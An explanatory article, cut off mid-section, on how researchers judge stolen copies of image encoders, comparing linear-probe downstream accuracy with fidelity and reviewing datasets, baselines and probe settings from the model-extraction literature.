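# Measuring the success of encoder theft: linear probes on downstream tasks compared with agreement of outputs

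## Encoders, embedding services and how a copy is made

Encoder theft means training a copy of an encoder using only the outputs the original returns to queries. An encoder is a machine-learning model that maps an input, such as a photograph, to an embedding, which is a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) meant for reuse in many different tasks. Several companies sell embeddings by the query, and since 2022 researchers have published ways of copying the encoders behind such services, along with defences. To tell whether an attack or a defence works, they have to decide how good a copy is. They usually train a simple classifier on the copy's embeddings and another on the original's, then compare the two accuracies. They can also compare the outputs of the two encoders directly, input by input, and a copy that does well on the first measure can do badly on this one.

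Embeddings are useful because raw pixel values are hard to work with. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and two photographs of the same dog, one slightly darker and shifted to the left, can differ in nearly every one. A good encoder gives those two photographs nearly the same embedding and gives a photograph of a lorry a quite different one. Sorting dogs from lorries is then easy, because their embeddings are far apart.

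### Training an encoder without labels

Supervised training needs a human-made label for every example, whereas self-supervised learning takes its training signal from the data itself. Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, mention two self-supervised tasks: predicting how far an image has been rotated, and predicting words hidden from a sentence. To do either task well, a model has to learn a fair amount about what images or sentences contain.

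Most of the image encoders in the theft experiments come from contrastive learning, and a method called SimCLR is the usual choice. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, describe it roughly as follows. Take a batch of $N$ images and make two randomly altered versions of each, for instance by flipping the image, shifting its colours or turning it grey. This gives $2N$ views. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of different images form negative pairs. The encoder $f$ turns each view $x_i$ into an embedding, and a small extra network $h$, the projection head, turns the embedding into a further vector $z_i = h(f(x_i))$. For a positive pair $(i, j)$ the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

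$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how heavily the closest vectors count. The numerator grows when the two views of one image have similar vectors, and the denominator grows when view $i$ also resembles views of other images. Lowering the loss therefore pulls the vectors of an image's two views together and pushes those of other images away, without using any labels. After training, the developer usually discards $h$ and keeps $f$. MoCo, another method that recurs in these papers, uses much the same loss but compares each view with a queue of vectors from recent batches.

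Training an encoder is expensive even without labels. Liu and colleagues cite figures of 432 hours on 592 graphics processors for CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. This expense is the main reason a firm might keep an encoder to itself and sell access, and also why someone might prefer to copy one.

### Buying embeddings, and buying labels

An embedding service runs the encoder on its own machines. The customer sends an input and gets back its embedding, which is a vector. Suppose a customer wants to recognise traffic signs and has several thousand labelled photographs of them. She sends each photograph to the service, stores the embedding, and trains a small classifier that maps embeddings to sign names. When a new photograph arrives, she queries the service again and feeds the embedding to her classifier. The encoder never changes. Traffic-sign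 recognition is the downstream task here, meaning a labelled problem that someone solves with the encoder's embeddings. Another customer can use the same encoder to recognise clothes or house numbers, and the provider doesn't need to know which task it is used for.

Clarifai, which sells image embeddings, charged $3.20 per 1,000 queries when Liu and colleagues ran their experiments. They paid $931.60 to train and test classifiers for four downstream tasks, which matches the price of one query for each of the roughly 291,000 images in the four datasets.

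Older services mostly sold classification. The customer sent a photograph, and the provider returned a label or a short list of scores, one per class. Researchers had studied the theft of such classifiers for years before anyone studied the theft of encoders. Encoders differ from classifiers in two ways that matter for measuring the success of a theft.

The first difference is the size of the output. A ten-class label service returns one label or at most ten scores per image, while the encoders Dziedzic and colleagues tested return between 512 and 2,048 numbers. They suspected that this larger output would make encoders easier to copy than classifiers, and their results are consistent with that. They copied a model trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs described below, once from its embeddings and once from its labels. On the CIFAR10 task, the copy made from embeddings reached 75.5%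 accuracy and the copy made from labels reached 66.9%, compared with 79.0% for the original. On house numbers, a task further from the original's training data, the gap between the copies was much wider, at 69.6% against 38.1%.

The other difference is that an input has no single correct embedding. Anyone can check a classifier's output for a photograph of a cat against the label "cat", but no label gives the correct value of the 417th number in that photograph's embedding. The loss above does not determine that number either. Rotating all of an encoder's embeddings in the same way, and adjusting the first layer of $h$ to undo the rotation, leaves every similarity in the formula unchanged, so training does not favor one version over the other. An embedding can therefore be called correct only by reference to another encoder.

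### How a copy is made

In encoder theft that reference is the target encoder, the original behind the service. The person making the copy collects some unlabelled inputs, sends them to the service, and keeps the embeddings that come back. These inputs are the query set. He then trains a model of his own, the stolen encoder, to return similar vectors for the same inputs. Sha, He and colleagues (2023), in *Can't Steal?*, describe the target's embedding as playing the part of a "ground truth" label. In its plainest form the training minimises the average distance

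$$\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(x), f_s(x)\big)$$

where $D$ is the query set, $f_t$ and $f_s$ are the target and stolen encoders, and $d$ is a measure of distance between vectors. Published attacks differ in the choice of $d$ and in what they add to this term. The cost can be small: Liu and colleagues copied the Clarifai encoder with 5,000 queries, for $16.

(Names vary. Some papers call the target encoder the "victim", the stolen encoder the "surrogate", and the query set the "surrogate dataset".)

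The formula contains no downstream task, so the copy is trained only to agree with the target. Yet researchers usually judge the finished copy by its accuracy on tasks such as digit or traffic-sign recognition. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They want a copy that supports classifiers as accurate as the target's, but nobody knows at the time of the theft which classifiers those will be, so they train for similar vectors instead. They reason that if two encoders return similar vectors for any input, classifiers built on them should have similar accuracy. That seems right, but it doesn't support the opposite inference, that a copy with similar accuracy closely reproduces the original.

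One of their comparisons shows how large the gap between the two is. The target encoder was trained on CIFAR10, and a classifier using its embeddings reached 80.67% on the downstream task of classifying traffic signs. The classifier was a small neural network with two hidden layers, whereas the more common choice is a linear probe, which has none. Every other encoder in the comparison used 2,500 images.

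| Encoder | Queries to the target | Accuracy on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoder | – | 80.67% |
| Copy trained to match the target's vectors on the query images only | 2,500 | 51.50% |
| Copy also trained to return those vectors for altered versions of the images | 2,500 | 79.17% |
| Encoder trained with SimCLR on the images, with no queries | 0 | 71.40% |

The last row is an independent encoder, trained without access to the target encoder or its private training data. It came within ten percentage points of the target and beat the plainer of the two copies by almost twenty. The independent encoder scored 71% on this task and that copy scored 51%, so neither score is evidence of whether an encoder was stolen. The full attack's 79.17% does look like a real gain from the queries, but that gain should be measured from the independent encoder's score, which makes it eight points,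 rather than from zero.

The choice of independent encoder also matters. In some tests, Dziedzic and colleagues use a model with the same architecture and training data as the target but a different random seed. This model is a useful comparison because it was not trained on the target's outputs, but it does not meet the strict definition of an independent encoder because it shares the target's training data.

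### The image datasets

Many papers use the same few image datasets as downstream tasks. An accuracy on any of them means little without knowing what guessing would score. Picking a class uniformly at random scores, on average, one divided by the number of classes on any dataset. Always picking the most common class scores that class's share of the test images, which can be much higher.

| Dataset | What the images show | Classes | Test images | Random guess | Always the commonest class |
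|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| CIFAR100 | Animals, plants, people, household objects, vehicles, scenery | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| STL10 | Animals and vehicles, at higher resolution | 10 | 8,000 | 10% | 10% |
| SVHN | Digits from house numbers in Google Street View | 10 | 26,032 | 10% | 20% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion products, in grey | 10 | 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
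| MNIST | Handwritten digits, in grey | 10 | 10,000 | 10% | 11% |
| GTSRB | German road signs | 43 | 12,630 | 2.3% | about 6% at most |

The two CIFAR sets are exactly balanced. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 1,000 test images for each class of CIFAR10 and 100 for each class of CIFAR100, all 32 pixels square. CIFAR100 is much harder because some of its classes are similar, such as otters and seals, or the five kinds of tree. According to Stanford's page for STL10, that set was inspired by CIFAR10 but has images 96 pixels square, fewer labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It therefore suits research on self-supervised learning, and theft experiments use it as pre-training data, as a query set and as a downstream task.

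On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, always guessing the most common digit scores about twice as well as guessing at random, which is right 10% of the time. *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020) gives the share of each digit in the test set, and the digit 1 accounts for 20%. One copy that Dziedzic and colleagues made of an encoder trained on ImageNet scored 23.8% on SVHN, compared with 79.39% for the target. The copy's score is less than four points above what always answering "1" would achieve, so comparing it only with random guessing could overstate how much useful information the copy kept.

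The road-sign classes in GTSRB are also uneven. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, built the set from about ten hours of video filmed from a car, and some signs are more common on German roads than others. With 43 classes, though, even the most common sign makes up only a small part of the set, so an accuracy of 50% is far above what guessing could achieve. Liu and colleagues consider GTSRB the hardest of their four tasks. MNIST is much easier. *NPC* (2022), a study of software testing for neural networks, reports 99.1% on it for a network of only five layers, so nearly any reasonable encoder will do well and a high score does little to identify the encoder.

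Developers mostly use ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, to train target encoders, and attackers draw query sets from it. It also overlaps with a downstream task. According to git-disl's *stl10 datset*, a page of dataset statistics, the images in STL10 come from ImageNet, so a copy trained on ImageNet queries and scored on STL10 is tested on images from the same source. In one set of experiments, Dziedzic and colleagues took 9,000 queries from the CIFAR10 test set and also used CIFAR10 as one of the tasks for scoring the copies. If they scored the copies on the standard test set of 10,000 images, they had already used nine tenths of those images, without their labels, for training.

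## Why a copy is judged by its usefulness

Before anyone copied an encoder, researchers working on stolen classifiers had noticed that "a good copy" can mean two different things. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish attackers by their goals. Some are motivated by theft, because a trained model is expensive and they want a working one for less. Others are doing reconnaissance and want a copy they can study in order to attack the original later, for instance by finding images that fool it (adversarial examples) or by working out whether a given record was in its training data (membership inference).

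The ordinary thief needs accuracy. He wants a copied classifier $\hat{O}$ that makes

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\hat{O}(x) = y\big]$$

as large as possible, where $x$ is an input and $y$ its true label. The original doesn't appear in this formula at all. An attacker on reconnaissance needs fidelity, meaning that the copy gives the same answer as the original whether or not that answer is right. The two aims conflict wherever the original makes mistakes. If it labels a photograph of a cat "dog", an accurate copy should answer "cat" and a faithful copy should answer "dog". Jagielski and colleagues call accuracy the easiest of the goals they consider, because the copy doesn't have to match the original's errors.

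Fidelity measures how closely a copy's outputs match the original's on a chosen range of inputs, such as ordinary photographs. Functional equivalence requires the same output on every possible input, including random noise that no customer would send. Even this doesn't require identical weights. In many networks, doubling the weights leading into a neuron and halving those leading out changes no outputs, so someone who sees only the outputs can't tell the two versions apart.

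Functional equivalence is a poor standard for judging trained copies because it is hard to reach or check. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks require exponentially many queries to copy exactly. They also prove that testing two networks for equivalence is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, even for someone who holds both sets of weights. They did recover small networks with one hidden layer directly from very precise outputs, but copies made by training fell well short of equivalence. Using Fashion-MNIST, they trained repeatedly on the same answers from the same original, changing only the random choices made during training. Agreement on the test images reached only about 93.4%, and fixing all the randomness they could control raised it to just 93.7%.

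### An encoder has no accuracy of its own

Accuracy is the share of predicted labels that match the true label $y$, but an encoder outputs embeddings rather than labels. Measuring its accuracy requires training a classifier on the embeddings of a labelled dataset, so the result depends on the dataset and the classifier as well as the encoder. For example, one target encoder that Liu and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 scored 97.90% on handwritten digits and 59.63% on house numbers.

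Fidelity is easier than accuracy to apply to encoders. Jagielski and colleagues define it using any measure of similarity between two outputs, although they only checked whether the labels matched. If the measure is the closeness of two embeddings, fidelity is defined for any two encoders with outputs of the same length, and no labels are needed. Functional equivalence can be applied in the same way. Researchers still mostly evaluate encoder theft by accuracy, and that choice needs a justification because accuracy is the only one of the three aims that requires a labelled downstream task.

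### The argument from usefulness

The papers on encoder theft give the justification in pieces. Put together, it goes like this:

1. An encoder is valuable because of the tasks people solve with it.
2. When a thief makes a copy, nobody knows which tasks those will be.
3. A few labelled datasets can stand for the tasks that will come.
4. So the copy's accuracy on those datasets, compared with the target's, measures how much of the target's value the thief has taken.

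The claim about value is convincing for commercial theft. Liu and colleagues mention that a thief could use a copy to open a rival paid service or to solve his own tasks without paying for queries. In both cases the copy is worth having if people can build accurate classifiers on it. The claim is less convincing for reconnaissance, where a copy that makes fewer mistakes than the target may be worth less.

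Whether the downstream tasks are unknown depends on the thief. Someone who plans to resell embeddings can't know what his customers will do with them. Dziedzic and colleagues make a similar point about the provider when they discuss a defence that slows down customers whose queries look abnormal. They write that almost any query to an encoder could be legitimate, since "we cannot anticipate any specific downstream task". But a thief who only wants to recognise traffic signs knows his task and doesn't care about the copy's accuracy on clothes or house numbers. Researchers don't always treat the tasks as unknown either. In *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested each copy on CIFAR10, one of their seven downstream datasets, after every pass through the training data and kept the best version.

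The weakest step is the claim that a few datasets can stand for the rest. If nobody can say which tasks will come, it is hard to see how anyone could know that five datasets represent them. The measured results also vary widely between tasks. In the experiments of Dziedzic and colleagues, the copy that scored 23.8% on house numbers scored 82.1% on Fashion-MNIST, where the target scored 91.9%. On STL10 the copy scored 13.1%, close to guessing, while the target scored 94.9%. Someone who had tested the copy only on Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothes would have concluded that it achieved nearly nine tenths of the target's performance.

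Testing on more tasks doesn't always settle which of two copies is better. For one of their training methods, Dziedzic and colleagues compared a copy made with 100,000 queries with one made with 200,000. The extra queries raised accuracy on CIFAR10 from 68.1% to 79.0% and on STL10 from 63.1% to 81.2%, but accuracy on house numbers fell from 61.5% to 48.3%. Which copy has more of the target's value depends on how much house numbers matter, and the argument includes no way to determine that.

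The datasets aren't a random sample of tasks. Liu et al. and Sha et al. both use image classification as the downstream task, but people also use embeddings for other tasks, such as searching for similar images. I would treat a very low score on one task as good evidence that the copy lost something useful. High scores on several tasks support only a guess about the others, though the guess is better the more the tested tasks differ from one another.

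Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would need a correction, because the score measures the value the thief now has, which did not necessarily all come from the target. Liu and colleagues report a copy that reached 77.04% on house numbers when its target reached 59.63%, a ratio of 129%, so some of the copy's value must have come from elsewhere. They suspect that the ImageNet pictures they used as queries resemble house numbers more than the target's own training images do. Wu and colleagues, who also made copies that beat their targets on some tasks, conjecture instead that the targets fitted their training data too closely. The choice of network also matters. When Liu and colleagues copied a target built on an older design, VGG19, the target scored 26.88% on traffic signs and the copy, built on a stronger design, scored 41.69%.

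Jagielski and colleagues counted an attack on a classifier as successful only if the copy beat a model trained without the original's help. The original had been trained on a billion Instagram images, while the attacker had only ImageNet. When trained on a tenth of ImageNet, the larger of their two networks reached 84.8% accuracy with labels from the original and 83.5% with ImageNet's own labels (counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the top five guesses). Querying the original therefore added 1.3 percentage points. For a stolen encoder, the equivalent comparison is with an encoder trained independently on the thief's own images.

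### The goals in the founding papers

Liu and colleagues treat similar vectors only as a means to downstream accuracy, as their method of training on altered images shows. To match the target exactly, they would have to query it for each altered image, which would take 252,500 queries with 2,500 images and 100 passes through the data. They instead train the copy to return, for each altered image, the embedding that the target gave for the unaltered one, which keeps the total at 2,500.

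The substitution works because a contrastive encoder gives an image and its altered version similar embeddings, and Liu and colleagues found that the attack produced similarly useful copies with and without it. But because the two embeddings aren't identical, the substitution trains the copy to respond less to alterations than the target does. Liu and colleagues also gave the altered images twenty times the weight of the originals. This does little harm if the thief wants good classifiers, but if he wants to know how the target responds to an altered image, he has trained his copy on slightly wrong answers.

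Dziedzic and colleagues name both accuracy and fidelity as goals for someone stealing a classifier. For encoders, they name only the goal of obtaining embeddings that perform well on many downstream tasks. They mention reconnaissance as a possible use of a stolen encoder, but they judge their attacks by the accuracy of a linear layer.

Sha and colleagues keep both goals but give them confusing names. Their "theft" adversary wants performance similar to the target's on downstream tasks. Their "utility" adversary wants a copy that also reproduces the target's behaviour and can be used to launch other attacks. So they report both accuracy and the agreement between the two encoders' classifiers. Wu and colleagues mention the same two goals and choose downstream performance.

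### Thieves who need sameness

Suppose a shop has stored the embeddings of ten million product photographs and finds similar products by comparing a new photograph's embedding with the stored ones. It now wants to replace the paid encoder with a stolen one that returns the same vectors, all rotated in the same way. A new linear probe trained on the rotated vectors can be as accurate as one trained on the originals, but the search would fail because the new vectors no longer line up with the stored ones. Classifiers already trained on the paid encoder's embeddings would fail for the same reason. This is a weaker objection to judging the copy by probe accuracy if the shop still has the photographs, since it could embed them all again with the stolen encoder.

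An attacker who wants a stand-in for the target, by contrast, needs the copy to make the same mistakes as the target. He looks for an altered image that fools a system built on the copy and hopes that it also fools the system built on the target. High agreement on ordinary images doesn't guarantee that it will. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment above, where models agreed on 93.4% of test images, Jagielski and colleagues found agreement of only 67.1% on adversarial examples. The attacker therefore needs fidelity on the kind of images he plans to use.

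Similarity between a stolen encoder and its target can also help the target's owner show that theft occurred. Dziedzic and colleagues trained a target encoder together with a small network that predicts, from an image's embedding, which of two ranges the image's rotation angle falls in. The network's accuracy was significantly better than chance on embeddings from stolen encoders, but about 50% on those from an independently trained encoder. Downstream accuracy could not have provided this evidence, because an independently trained encoder can be just as accurate as a stolen one.

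The appropriate measure therefore depends on what someone wants from the copy:

| Purpose | What the copy needs | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sell embeddings for new tasks | Usefulness across many tasks | Stolen accuracy on varied tasks, compared with the target and an independent encoder |
| Solve one known task | Usefulness on that task | Stolen accuracy on that task |
| Replace the target behind stored vectors or existing classifiers | Nearly the same vectors | Embedding agreement, or the accuracy of a transferred probe (one trained on the target's embeddings and applied unchanged to the copy's) |
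| Prepare attacks on a system built on the target | The same mistakes on the images used in the attack | Prediction agreement on those images, or the share of attacks that carry over |

### The distinction in recent work

Recent surveys still distinguish accuracy from fidelity, though not always clearly. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) list three common measures for stolen classifiers: accuracy, fidelity, and transferability, meaning whether adversarial examples made for the copy also fool the original. They criticise many papers for reporting too few of these. Of the 97 papers they collected on copying a model's behaviour, 47 concern image classifiers. They consider the work on everything else, including encoders, too scattered to draw general conclusions about how to evaluate it.

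Much of the confusion comes from researchers using "functionality" to mean different things. Liu and colleagues use it to mean downstream accuracy. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, use "functionality replication" for a copy that produces similar outputs, which is closer to fidelity. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines functionality stealing as replicating the original's prediction performance with a substitute that gives consistent outputs, which combines both aims. So a claim that a thief "stole the functionality" of an encoder is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers measured. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, list fidelity and task performance as separate measures and decline to rank attacks whose evaluations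 aren't comparable.

Fidelity has also been criticized. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, argue that a thief's queries leave many different copies possible, all of which agree with the original about equally often. They stole classifiers trained on census data and made sets of 5,000 variants of each copy by randomly switching off a small share of its neurons. On a task of predicting income, with few neurons switched off, between 20% and 74% of people received a different prediction from at least one variant. These figures are high partly because they count a person if any one of 5,000 variants disagrees, whereas a thief would use a single model. The variant that differed most from the reference model did so for 8% to 10% of people. That still matters to someone who needs the original's decision in a particular case, and an average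 agreement score would not show which cases are affected.

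## How a linear probe is trained and scored

The accuracies quoted so far come from classifiers trained on embeddings, the simplest of which is a linear probe. The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer in a network without changing the network.

Researchers in self-supervised learning use the same tool to compare encoders by their final embeddings. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) call this the linear evaluation protocol in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, which introduced SimCLR. They took the protocol from earlier work and treat the probe's test accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the embeddings. Dziedzic and colleagues follow Chen and colleagues' protocol for stolen encoders.

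### Fitting the probe

The researcher needs an encoder $f$, whose weights stay fixed throughout, and a downstream dataset of $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ from $K$ classes. She first computes the embedding $f(x_i)$ of every training image. The probe has a weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$, with as many numbers as the embedding, and one further number $b_c$. It gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c$, and a function called softmax turns the $K$ scores into probabilities:

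$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(w_k \cdot f(x) + b_k)}$$

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{K} \lVert w_c \rVert^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe gives the correct class a low probability. In the example, an image contributes 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The second term is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training images. The constant $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty, and some researchers set $\lambda$ to zero.

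Alain and Bengio point out that this problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. If training reaches the minimum, the fitted probe depends only on the embeddings, the labels and $\lambda$. Researchers often stop earlier, so the optimiser and the length of training also affect the probe.

To score the probe, the researcher computes embeddings for images she didn't use for training, takes the probe's highest-scoring class for each image, and counts how many match the labels.

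### Target accuracy, stolen accuracy and their ratio

To judge a theft, she goes through the whole procedure twice with the same labelled images. The target encoder $f_t$ gives her one classifier, $g_t$, and the stolen encoder $f_s$ gives her another, $g_s$. Liu and colleagues define target accuracy (TA) and stolen accuracy (SA) on $m$ test images as

$$\mathrm{TA} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[g_t(f_t(x_j)) = y_j\big], \qquad \mathrm{SA} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[g_s(f_s(x_j)) = y_j\big]$$

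where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The accuracy ratio is SA/TA. When Dziedzic and colleagues copied an encoder trained on CIFAR10, the best copy made without data augmentation reached 76.9% on CIFAR10 and the target reached 79.0%, a ratio of 97.3%.

Neither formula compares $f_s$ with $f_t$, or $g_s$ with $g_t$, so the two classifiers can have entirely different weights. Even a copy with useless embeddings gets a ratio above zero: on a balanced ten-class task where the target scores 79.0%, it would be right 10% of the time and get a ratio of about 13%.

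### Why researchers keep the classifier simple

A powerful classifier can make up for a poor embedding by doing work that a better encoder would already have done. Alain and Bengio explain this with information theory. Each layer of a network computes its output from the layer before, so an embedding can't contain more information about an image than the pixels did. A good encoder arranges that information so that a simple classifier can use it. They measured this with probes on six successive layers of ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet. Each probe received 1,024 features per image, and the error fell from 77% at the first of these layers to 51% at the last. A sufficiently powerful classifier could work from the pixels alone, so its accuracy would be weak evidence of the encoder's quality.

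A linear probe on 512 features and ten classes has $512 \times 10 + 10 = 5{,}130$ parameters. The classifier that Liu and colleagues used, with its hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, has

$$(512 \times 512 + 512) + (512 \times 256 + 256) + (256 \times 10 + 10) = 396{,}554$$

parameters, about 77 times as many. Between its layers it also sets negative values to zero, so it can separate classes that no linear probe could separate. It is therefore not a linear probe, although people often cite its results beside those of Dziedzic and colleagues. If a copy keeps the target's information in a less convenient form, hidden layers may recover some of it and raise the accuracy ratio. Liu and colleagues did vary the number of hidden units and found that their attack still worked, but this doesn't tell us what a linear probe would have scored.

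A strong classifier is riskiest when there are few labels. Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, compared four encoders with the same architecture but different training. The task was to sort 37 photographs of emeralds into three grades by their visible flaws. They trained each classifier on 36 photographs, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every photograph. As a control, they replaced the embeddings with random numbers. The scores below are AUC values, where guessing averages 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. XGBoost is a non-linear classifier that combines many decision trees.

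| Embeddings | Logistic regression (linear) | XGBoost (non-linear) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on labelled images | 0.768 | 0.604 |
| SigLIP2, trained to match images with texts | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of images | 0.636 | 0.713 |
| DINOv3, trained by self-distillation | 0.625 | 0.470 |
| Random numbers | 0.474 | 0.689 |

MAE came third with the linear classifier and first with XGBoost. Hackett and colleagues suggest that its embeddings contain useful information in a form that a linear classifier can't use. They may be right, but with 37 images, the XGBoost scores are poor evidence about any of these encoders. Under XGBoost, random numbers scored only 0.024 less than MAE, and they scored higher than the encoder that had done best with the linear classifier.

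Linear probes can also score fairly well on embeddings that were not learned. On MNIST, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of a network with random weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. In *geo-eval-harness*, Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) compared 100 encoders on satellite and aerial images. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, a linear probe reached 67.4% using only simple statistics of each colour channel, while the encoder with the best average rank reached 96.5%. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) therefore compares each trained encoder with a randomly initialised one of the same architecture. The same control would be useful in theft experiments, because it shows how much of the stolen encoder's accuracy comes from the architecture and the labels.

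A stronger classifier is also worth trying, because customers may use any classifier they like and overfitting is less of a concern with tens of thousands of labels. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* uses a linear probe to measure how much information is directly accessible and a small network with one hidden layer to find information that is harder to extract. If a copy did much worse than its target with the linear probe but equally well with the small network, the theft would have preserved the information but made it harder to extract.

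### Nearest neighbours and fine-tuning

Nearest-neighbour classification (k-NN) involves no training. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) gives a typical procedure. For each test image, the classifier finds the $k$ training images whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the test image's embedding, then predicts the most common label among them. The paper reports the better result from $k = 10$ and $k = 20$.

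Because k-NN has so few settings, some researchers report it as a check on the linear probe. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) gives both scores on ImageNet for encoders trained with two self-supervised methods, DINO and SimSiam, on the same architecture for the same number of epochs (passes through the data). After 100 epochs, DINO scored 71.93% and SimSiam 68.20% with the linear probe, compared with 66.28% and 57.47% with k-NN. If SimSiam's encoder were a copy of DINO's, its accuracy ratio would be 95% with the linear probe and 87% with k-NN. The ratios probably differ because a linear probe can give more weight to the features that matter for the task, whereas k-NN uses the similarities between the encoder's outputs as they are.

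Fine-tuning, unlike a probe, continues training the encoder itself on the labelled data. It measures how good the encoder's weights are as a starting point. Chen and colleagues report it separately from linear evaluation. In a theft experiment, fine-tuning would make the comparison between copy and target uneven, because the thief can fine-tune the copy, while a paying customer receives only embeddings and can't fine-tune the target.

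### Choices that move the score

Researchers who use a linear probe still have many choices to make, and they choose differently. Lehmann and colleagues cite an audit of 152 papers on satellite-image encoders, which found 47 cases where papers reported scores at least five points apart for the same model, benchmark and protocol. In 18 of these, the difference was at least ten points.

**Regularisation.** Lehmann and colleagues fitted probes for five encoders on five datasets while varying $C$, a constant that weakens the penalty as it grows. Test accuracy varied by between 11.7 and 38.5 points, but the range of $C$, from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{2}$, included settings that few people would choose. A more realistic mistake is to leave $C$ at 1, the default in scikit-learn, which lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average and 7.8 at worst. The best value also differed between encoders, with a median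 of $10^{-2.2}$ for one and $10^{0.4}$ for another, a factor of about 400. Using the same $C$ for a target and its copy can therefore favour one of them.

Tuning the penalty can also help a bad encoder much more than a good one. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), using a tuned penalty instead of a fixed one raised the $R^2$ of linear probes (the share of variation that the probe explains) from 0.88 to 0.91 on a trained DINOv3 encoder, and from 0.33 to 0.66 on the same architecture with random weights.

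**Feature scaling.** Suppose a copy returns the target's embeddings multiplied by 0.1. To produce the same scores, a probe on the copy needs weights ten times as large, which makes the penalty on the squared weights 100 times as large. With the same $\lambda$, the copy's probe would usually be different and often less accurate, although the embeddings contain the same information. Researchers can avoid this by standardising each feature (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation). *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* standardises features for a related reason, to avoid tuning the learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each encoder.

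Scaling matters in encoder theft because some attacks train the copy with cosine distance, which ignores vector length. Liu and colleagues found that a copy of their CIFAR10 encoder scored 61.07% on traffic signs when trained with cosine distance and 79.43% with Euclidean distance. They attribute the gap to the lost length information. Some of it might instead come from training the downstream classifier at one fixed learning rate on embeddings of different lengths.

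**Number of labels.** *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested 40 encoders of DNA sequences on 100 tasks. It scored the probes with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. The average score fell from 0.488 with all the labels to 0.253 with ten per class and 0.106 with one per class. With ten per class, one encoder lost 35% of its score and another lost 65%, so an accuracy ratio based on full training sets may not hold for a customer with only a few labels. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), which tests encoders of brain recordings, scores levelled off at around 40 samples per class on the two datasets examined, and the ranking of encoders stayed largely the same as with the full data.

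**Image resolution and preparation.** Liu and colleagues shrank every image to 32 pixels square in their main experiments but used 224 pixels when they copied encoders from Google and OpenAI, so the two sets of accuracies aren't directly comparable. Lehmann and colleagues tested segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, and found that going from 224 to 512 pixels raised scores on one dataset by 3.0 points on average and by up to 7.0. They also found that scaling pixel values as in the encoder's original training, rather than by the statistics of the downstream dataset, raised scores by 1.8 points on average, though individual scores changed by as much as 37.5.

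Liu and colleagues trained their classifier for 500 epochs, while 100 is common for linear probes. The extra epochs should make little difference if both runs get close to the minimum of the loss. Lehmann and colleagues tuned and compared two optimisers on ten pairs of encoder and dataset. The mean accuracies were 80.0% and 79.7%, but the whole search took 1.4 minutes with the first optimiser and 72.5 minutes with the second.

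### How far the protocol changes the ranking

A protocol change that reorders the encoders matters more than one that lowers every score by five points, which does little harm to a comparison. Researchers usually measure reordering with Kendall's tau, which is the share of encoder pairs that two protocols put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0.60 means that the protocols agree on 80% of the pairs and disagree on 20%.

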